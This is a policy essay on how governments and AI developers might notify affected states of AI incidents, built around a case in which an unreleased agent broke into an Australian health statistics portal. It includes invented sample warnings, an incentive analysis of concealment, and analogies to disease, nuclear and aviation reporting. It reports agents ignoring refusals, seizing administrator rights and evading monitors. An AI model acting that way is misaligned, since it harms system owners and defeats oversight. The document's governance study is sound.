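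The phrase "regulatory authorities" in Article 78(5) could be hard to apply to Australia. The country has announced an AI safety regulator but not yet set it up. The Signals Directorate defends networks and gathers intelligence, and Services Australia runs benefits and health programmes, so on a narrow reading neither would qualify. An arrangement should name in advance the offices that may receive warnings, including cyber agencies.

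Article 78(4) may offer another route, because it provides that the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. The safer reading is that it preserves powers the authorities have under other laws and adds none, since a general permission to warn anyone would leave the conditions in Article 78(5) with little purpose. It is therefore uncertain whether the office may warn Australia without an arrangement.

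The simplest solution is to write a warning without confidential information. A message asking Services Australia to check the portal's logs covering one hour on 18 June, and to telephone OpenAI, would reveal no source code and hardly any trade secrets. OpenAI might object to being named, because this would disclose that the company had filed a report. Asking for its consent would take one call, and after the events of the summer OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse.

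### Two versions of the same warning

The American agency could have sent the first message below to Australia on 12 August. The second would go to all governments once Services Australia had closed the flaw. Both messages are invented, including their deadlines, the annex, OpenAI's assurance that the run had ended and the advice to the recipients. The other facts come from the case.

> TLP:AMBER. This first notice of an AI incident (version 1, 12 August 2026) is for the Australian Signals Directorate, which may share it with Services Australia, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. Some of it may turn out to be wrong. On 18 June, between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC, an AI agent from OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agent was an unreleased model in internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards. It was looking for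 figures on medicine spending, and we have no sign that anyone told it to break in. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read program files and settings, and left a small test file. OpenAI has found no access to patient records. It has not ruled out access to credentials, so please treat every password and key on the server as stolen. OpenAI says the run has ended, but others can probably still exploit the flaw. Please restrict access to the portal now and keep its logs. The encrypted annex contains network addresses and the commands. OpenAI learned of this during a review of past runs and may find more cases. We cannot yet estimate the chance of a repeat. We will write again on 14 August, even if we have nothing new. Please confirm receipt by telephone within two hours.

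The official who writes this notification does not have to know why the model ignored the portal's refusals. The logs of a single run would supply nearly all of the contents. The line about credentials is a good example of how to report something the sender does not yet know, because it gives the recipient something to do while the sender finds out. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI gave a finding about credentials that turned out to be wrong.

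> TLP:CLEAR. To all governments. AI incident, version 1. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, then in internal training and evaluation, was looking for figures that a government health statistics website did not publish, and used a flaw in the site to reach internal files. OpenAI has found no access to personal records, and the agency that runs the site has fixed the flaw. Agents with similar tasks may have tried other official statistics sites. If you run one, check your logs from May onwards for a series of refused requests followed by access to internal files, and check whether the public search page can run commands on the server. If you find either, replace all passwords and keys on the server. OpenAI is still reviewing past runs and may contact you directly. We will send an update within 14 days, and our contact point can put you in touch with OpenAI.

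The second version omits the portal's name, the hour and the method. A foreign statistics office can act without these details, and an attacker would learn little from what remains. Australia should decide when the message goes out, because its portal is at risk if that happens too early. The sender should write the message expecting it to leak, because it goes to more than 190 governments. Marking it TLP:GREEN would look more discreet but would not prevent a leak.

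The notification should name OpenAI unless the company has a stronger objection than harm to its reputation. Governments that find a similar trace need to know whom to ask, and several developers had agents loose in other people's systems that summer. Naming the company is the most debatable choice, because leaving the name out would spare it some embarrassment and might make the next developer more willing to report.

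The AI Incident Database lists the case publicly as incident 1707. The entry's title names the developer and the portal and indicates that the agent was on a research task. That is enough for someone who studies AI incidents, but an official in another country would still have to work out what to look for in their own country.

### Late, vague, misdirected or abandoned

A recipient can tell that a notification is late by comparing the day the sender learned of the event with the day it sent the message. In the Medicare case, these dates were at least 29 days apart. If the message omits the first date, the recipient should ask for it. A first message with no open questions also suggests that the sender waited until it had answers.

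The recipient of a vague notification will first reply mostly with questions. "An AI system may have interacted with Australian government services" would have been true in August, but no technician could have used it to search a log. OpenAI's email was much better. Services Australia still took from Friday to Tuesday to confirm the flaw. Some checking was unavoidable, since anybody can write to a public mailbox and claim to be OpenAI, but a message from a known contact point with a log extract attached would have needed less checking.

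A notification sent to the wrong office may go unanswered. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had also learned to use "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. An automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the message, so a sender who has not heard from a named person within a few hours should telephone, and then try a second office. The recipient also needs to pass the notification on quickly, since almost all of the nine days it took to inform the prime minister's office passed inside the Australian government.

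The sign of an abandoned notification is that the first message is still the latest on file after the facts have changed. Staff who relied on OpenAI's email had no particular reason to change the portal's passwords. It is unclear whether OpenAI privately corrected the email before its public statement on 28 September. If a message gives a date for the next one, the recipient can notice such a lapse, provided that someone there records the date and calls if it passes without a message.

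## Why voluntary reporting falls short, and what other fields did about it

The 84-day delay in the Medicare case probably broke no reporting law, and Australia might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. Many organisations that discover an AI risk are in a similar position. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists a lack of incentives to disclose among the gaps in AI incident reporting. Health, nuclear and aviation authorities have worked on the same problem for decades, with mixed results.

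### What silence costs a developer

A developer that considers only its own interests stays silent when reporting costs more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's costs.

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's systems. Reporting the break-in would cost the developer $10 million in legal work, bad publicity and a delayed product. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that somebody traces the break-in to it. It would then lose $40 million, because customers and officials would also punish the concealment. Silence costs $4 million on average, so the developer stays silent. Now suppose the developer finds in its own laboratory that an unreleased model evades monitoring. There is no victim to notice, so the chance of discovery is only 1% and silence costs $0.4 million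 on average.

| Rule | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Average cost of hiding the break-in ($ million) | Average cost of hiding the laboratory finding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 10 | 10% × 40 = 4: silent | 1% × 40 = 0.4: silent |
| Duty with a $1 million fine | 10 | 10% × 41 = 4.1: silent | 1% × 41 = 0.41: silent |
| Duty with a $100 million fine | 10 | 10% × 140 = 14: reports | 1% × 140 = 1.4: silent |
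| Inspections, no fine | 10 | 30% × 40 = 12: reports | 10% × 40 = 4: silent |
| Leniency for those who report, no fine | 3 | 10% × 40 = 4: reports | 1% × 40 = 0.4: silent |
| Inspections and leniency | 3 | 30% × 40 = 12: reports | 10% × 40 = 4: reports |

A small fine makes almost no difference to the decision. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which raises the cost of hiding the break-in by only $0.1 million. For the laboratory finding, a fine would have to exceed $960 million to change the decision. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, so a company with a turnover of more than $32 billion could face one that large. But a regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum for failing to report something that hurt nobody.

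*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's. Even Article 55 of the AI Act is incomplete by this standard, because it sets no period.

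Inspections raise the chance of discovery. An inspector who can read a sample of test logs would do more to get laboratory findings reported than any realistic fine, although in the example the developer reports them only if the regulator also promises leniency. The regulator has to reserve that leniency for companies that report before they are caught. If it also cut the loss for companies it caught from $40 million to $20 million, hiding the break-in would cost $2 million on average and reporting it $3 million, so the developer would again say nothing.

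The disclosures of July 2026 only partly fit this reasoning. OpenAI went public after Hugging Face had announced the attack and told the police, so the chance of discovery was already high. Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain, because no victim had reported the break-ins it disclosed. Anthropic may have thought that a confession would do it less damage just after a rival's bigger one, or its staff may have believed that the victims should know, which is the kind of motive this reasoning leaves out. The reasoning also depends on a company understanding what it has found, and OpenAI did not in June.

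### Why a government might keep a warning to itself

Governments have even less reason to report, because a warning helps other countries but harms the state that sends it. The home state may embarrass a company it regards as a national asset, reveal what its agencies can detect, and show competitors how far its developers have got. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a warning costs the home state $5 million and saves the affected state $50 million. The two countries together would gain $45 million, but the home state would lose $5 million.

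Reciprocity solves this if both countries have warnings to send. Two states that each send one warning and receive one are both $45 million better off. A state that sends nine for every one it receives gains only $5 million, and it loses money if it sends more than ten. The United States is probably near that point with Portugal or Australia. China has frontier developers and can send warnings back, which may help to explain why the United States' first dedicated channel for AI incidents is with China. Smaller states can offer logs from their damaged systems, which the developer may need to find out what its agent did.

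Public health provides some evidence that governments respond to such incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied the meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported cases risked stricter treatment of their pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, which gave them a reason to report. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. Once the vaccine was available, the share of countries reporting rose by 6.2 percentage points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, changed much less.

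The number of countries reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the region where outbreaks are common. Governments outside the belt could plausibly claim to have no cases, which those inside it could hardly do. Research-stage AI risks are similarly easy to leave unreported, since outsiders have little basis for doubting a company or government that reports nothing.

The study is observational, and the fall under the Saudi rule looks smaller and statistically weaker when measles is the comparison. WHO also improved its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that the improved method explains the recovery, because it should have helped most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it.

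### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states and contain the most developed rules for warnings between governments. They rest on a bargain in which states report outbreaks early and, in return, other states limit the damage they do to the reporting country's trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to the first international sanitary conference in 1851.

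Officials decide whether to report an event by using a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations. Four diseases always count: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* asks four questions:

- Does the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary?
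- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Could it well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are positive, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. *Risk assessment*, a guide from the Pan American Health Organization, explains that the 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the event. Under the regulations, countries should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so three days can pass between the first report to the national authorities and the notification to WHO.

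The instrument would suit AI well. When OpenAI's agents seized administrator rights over an internal service on 26 June, nobody outside the company had been harmed. But the event was unexpected, and its effects could have spread abroad because some agents had already reached the internet. Those two facts would have been enough for a notification. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of listing events that always count. Their procedure escalates a case immediately if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. Developers would need similar lists, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays the researcher Ortega's recommendation that they decide in advance which events to report.

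Article 9 of the regulations lets WHO use reports from doctors, journalists and others, so it does not have to wait for a government to come forward. WHO can then ask the government concerned to verify the reports, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. In the calculation above, these outside reports raise the chance of discovery. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to such sources has reduced the incentive to hide outbreaks, and gives the SARS epidemic as an example. China at first feared that disclosing SARS would damage its economy and trade.

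Amendments from 2024, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), slightly strengthen WHO's position. If a government declines WHO's offer to help assess an event and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states. Under the previous wording, it "may" share this information.

COVID-19 showed both the value and the limits of this system. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a local health commission's website and from an online disease-monitoring network. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Outside sources had revealed the outbreak but could not show its size. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* attributes a delay of several weeks in the global response to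 late local reporting of the outbreak and its extent.

Other governments have also broken the understanding that countries that report outbreaks won't face unnecessary travel restrictions. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a finding that more than 30% of governments violated WHO's travel recommendations during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries suspended flights within days, and every health ministry could see that South Africa had been penalized for reporting promptly. But *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* says reviews of the Ebola epidemic suggested that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of its 11,000 deaths.

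AI differs from public health in who has the information. Health ministries hear from hospitals that they run or regulate, while private developers hold most of the evidence about AI models and may not have to report any of it to their government. The regulations also require a state to report events within its own territory. An outbreak happens where the patients are, but an AI agent can run in one country and do damage in another, so an AI rule would have to say which country reports or require both to.

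### Nuclear accidents

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it entered into force within weeks.

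The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, any state that an accident physically affects or may affect. The duty covers likely releases of radioactive material as well as actual ones, if they could cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety.

The state's first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state then adds what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events and the protective measures, and it can share information in confidence. Each state names a contact point that is always available. The Council of Europe's clause on exchanging information about AI contains almost none of this.

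The list of facilities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes research reactors. It also covers the use of radioactive isotopes in research. Fallout that crosses a border can harm the neighbouring country whether the reactor was used for power or research. This is a good precedent for including research-stage risks in an AI treaty. The list does not include accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may choose to report under Article 3.

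The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990, separately from the convention, to explain the severity of nuclear events to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. Ratings are based on harm to people and the environment, the loss of barriers inside the facility, and the failure of safety precautions, so an event can be rated even if no radioactive material escaped. But ratings can change long after the danger begins, so the scale is no guide to whether a first warning is needed. Japan raised Fukushima to 7 about a month after the accident.

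The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Serious accidents are too rare to show clearly how well it works. In one discouraging case, in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state admitted to the release. The levels measured in Europe were harmless, so the duty to notify may never have applied. The convention sets no numerical threshold for when a release is significant to another state's radiological safety, so a reluctant government can decide that its own release was not significant.

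European governments still knew that something had happened, because their instruments had detected the ruthenium. AI incidents have no agreed physical sign like this. Portugal has no instrument for determining whether an intruder in a hospital's network is an escaped agent, an ordinary criminal or a foreign service, let alone whether a model in California has begun to evade its monitors.

### Aviation

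Aviation has separate rules for accidents and for mistakes that did no damage. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires the state where an accident or serious incident happens to notify the aircraft's states of registry, operation, design and manufacture with a minimum of delay. A serious incident is one that nearly became an accident, so a near collision between two airliners can trigger this duty. Gomez and colleagues count the annex's no-blame investigations of near misses among the precedents for AI.

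The initial notice usually goes from the country where the aircraft came down to the manufacturer's home state. If the investigation reveals a design fault, the state of design must send the safety information to every country that has notified it of having that type of aircraft on its register. AI has no such rule, so if Portugal told the United States about the agent that locked the hospital's booking system, the United States would not have to warn the other countries whose hospitals dealt with the same agent.

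Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. The United States set up its system for this in 1976, after a crash near Washington in December 1974 killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend and did so too early on the approach. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding and told their company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

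Pilots now send such reports to NASA, the American space agency, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, but each report can still reveal a hazard.

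Aviation's reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, so others can learn from a report without a name, and it seldom identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of the test might be enough to identify the developer. The content of AI reports is also more dangerous. An account of how a model got past its monitors could help someone else do the same, whereas a warning that pilots misread a certain chart does not help anyone crash an aircraft.

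### Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention gives some idea of how well reporting works with almost no enforcement. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks and related matters. They agreed to do this at a conference rather than in the treaty itself, and a state that sends no declaration faces no penalty.

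CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, both records at the time. The 2024 total represents about 60% of the 189 parties. The annual deadline is 15 April, and 108 states had reported by 12 September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has no enforcement powers. In 2022 the parties agreed to increase its staff from three to four.

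These figures overstate what the parties learn from each other. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. CBW Events suggests that states may hold back because they are unsure what the declarations achieve. Shortening the forms would probably bring in more declarations with less information in each, and lengthening them would probably do the opposite. The parties were still arguing about changes to the forms in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

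A voluntary system for AI incidents would probably have a response rate below 60%, because an AI warning often means admitting that something went wrong, while a laboratory declaration is a routine form. But the response rate for laboratory declarations has risen for about a decade without any penalties, so electronic forms and practical help may increase reporting.

Missing declarations are also easier to detect than missing AI warnings. Every party owes a declaration each spring, so anyone can count the missing ones, whereas nobody knows how many AI warnings a government should have sent.

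Governments could reduce that difference with a regular "nil return", a quarterly statement that they know of no AI incident or hazard affecting another country. An official willing to say nothing might hesitate to sign a false statement. Governments could also publish how many reports they receive and answer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries against a checklist that includes whether a government has published records of handling specific incidents since 2024 and whether its reporting rules explicitly cover near misses.

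### A duty to notify affected states

A treaty on the nuclear model would cover cases where a home state knows about a danger to another country and doesn't disclose it. No government appears to have formally proposed one for AI. Singapore wants companies to share details of incidents immediately. Paul Triolo has suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a trigger for the US-China channel, and a wider agreement could use the same trigger.

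General international law offers some support. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that would oblige a state to notify others without delay of an emergency involving a hazardous activity that is likely to affect them. But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only activities whose physical consequences risk significant harm. They might apply to an AI agent that shut down a power grid but probably not to one that copied a database.

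The states with the most to report would have the least reason to join a reporting treaty. In 1986 every government with a reactor also had to worry about its neighbours' reactors, and the Soviet Union had just suffered serious consequences for its silence about Chernobyl. The United States has no comparable reason to exchange reporting commitments with Brazil. A treaty could still begin without the United States, since the nuclear convention needed only three states to enter into force, but the first members would mostly share what they had learned from incidents that harmed them. Even a state that was home to AI developers and willing to join would first need to require those developers to report to it.

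### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

In 2024 the think tank IAPS proposed that developers and others who find a dangerous capability in a model should report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important findings to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. This resembles established practice for software flaws, where the finder tells the manufacturer privately and publishes later, often after 90 days. The proposed system would apply before anyone was hurt, unlike most of the EU and California reporting triggers.

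A software manufacturer can fix its flaw within those 90 days, but no patch can eliminate an AI capability everywhere. If a new model can break into hospital networks, thousands of hospitals may have to update their systems, and a warning to that many hospitals will not stay secret. The time available also depends on how soon another developer builds a model with the same skill, perhaps one that anyone can download.

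The proposal therefore looks most useful where a few organisations can provide most of the defence, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Its coordinator would be American, so other countries would receive a finding only if the United States chose to share it.

### A shared severity scale

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents, which makes it hard to compare how companies and countries prioritise them. Gomez and colleagues would start by standardising the categories of harm. With a shared scale, one government would less often treat an event as trivial while another treats it as an emergency.

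A poorly designed severity scale could hide serious harm. Gomez and colleagues applied a five-level scale to a wave of sexual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and to psychological harm among chatbot users. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. Regulators clearly treated the harm as severe, but the scale could not combine the categories to reflect that.

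A scale that measured only harm would also rate most research-stage risks at zero. The nuclear scale avoids this by counting failed precautions, and an AI scale could count the safeguards a model got past and record what finally stopped it. OpenAI's agents would have scored high on that measure before they reached Hugging Face. Such a rating would help in comparing cases afterwards, but governments should not wait for it before sending a warning, because they and the company would argue about the number.

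### A neutral clearing house

The coordinator that IAPS proposed would act as a clearing house within the United States, and NVIDIA's alliance has drafted plans for one within industry. Neither would be an international public body like the IAEA, which passes nuclear notifications to the states concerned, or WHO, which normally keeps a government's report confidential while it checks the facts. An international public body could connect reports that look unimportant on their own, such as OpenAI's letters to organisations in several countries. It could also help a government that does not know which countries a danger affects.

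The most serious problem is theft. An office that held records of every developer's unfixed flaws and most alarming test results would be a target for every capable intelligence service, and the United States and China would be unlikely to trust the same staff with them. The clearing house should therefore hold only the time, the country, the kind of system involved, and the name of someone who knows more. That would be enough to connect the letters, but to judge how dangerous a model is, governments would still have to rely on the developer or on an institute that had tested the model.

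### Protected reporting by staff

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a right to warn about risks without retaliation. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. The bill would protect workers who tell federal authorities or Congress about security lapses or substantial dangers to the public.

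This proposal addresses the smallest figure in the calculation, the 1% chance that anyone discovers a laboratory finding. If staff reports raised it to 10% and the regulator promised leniency, the developer in the example would itself report the finding. People also notice faults that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

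Companies can reasonably object that an employee may misunderstand a test or reveal something dangerous while reporting it. Companies might also respond by letting fewer people see the results, which would make testing worse. A confidential office that understood the technology and had no power to punish anyone, as in aviation, would reduce these risks. In a team of six, though, the company could probably guess who had called. An engineer in San Francisco who warned the Australian government directly would fall outside the protection, so Australia would still depend on the US government to pass on the warning.

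### A reward for reporting

None of these proposals gives a developer or a home state much in return for a warning. In the meningitis study, more countries reported once they received vaccine in return. If a developer reports an incident within a day, affected states could give it the traces its agent left on their systems. The developer often cannot see these traces itself and may need them to stop the next incident. Affected states could also promise not to restrict the developer's products solely because it reported. South Africa faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021, so states would be wise to put that promise in writing before the first report arrives.
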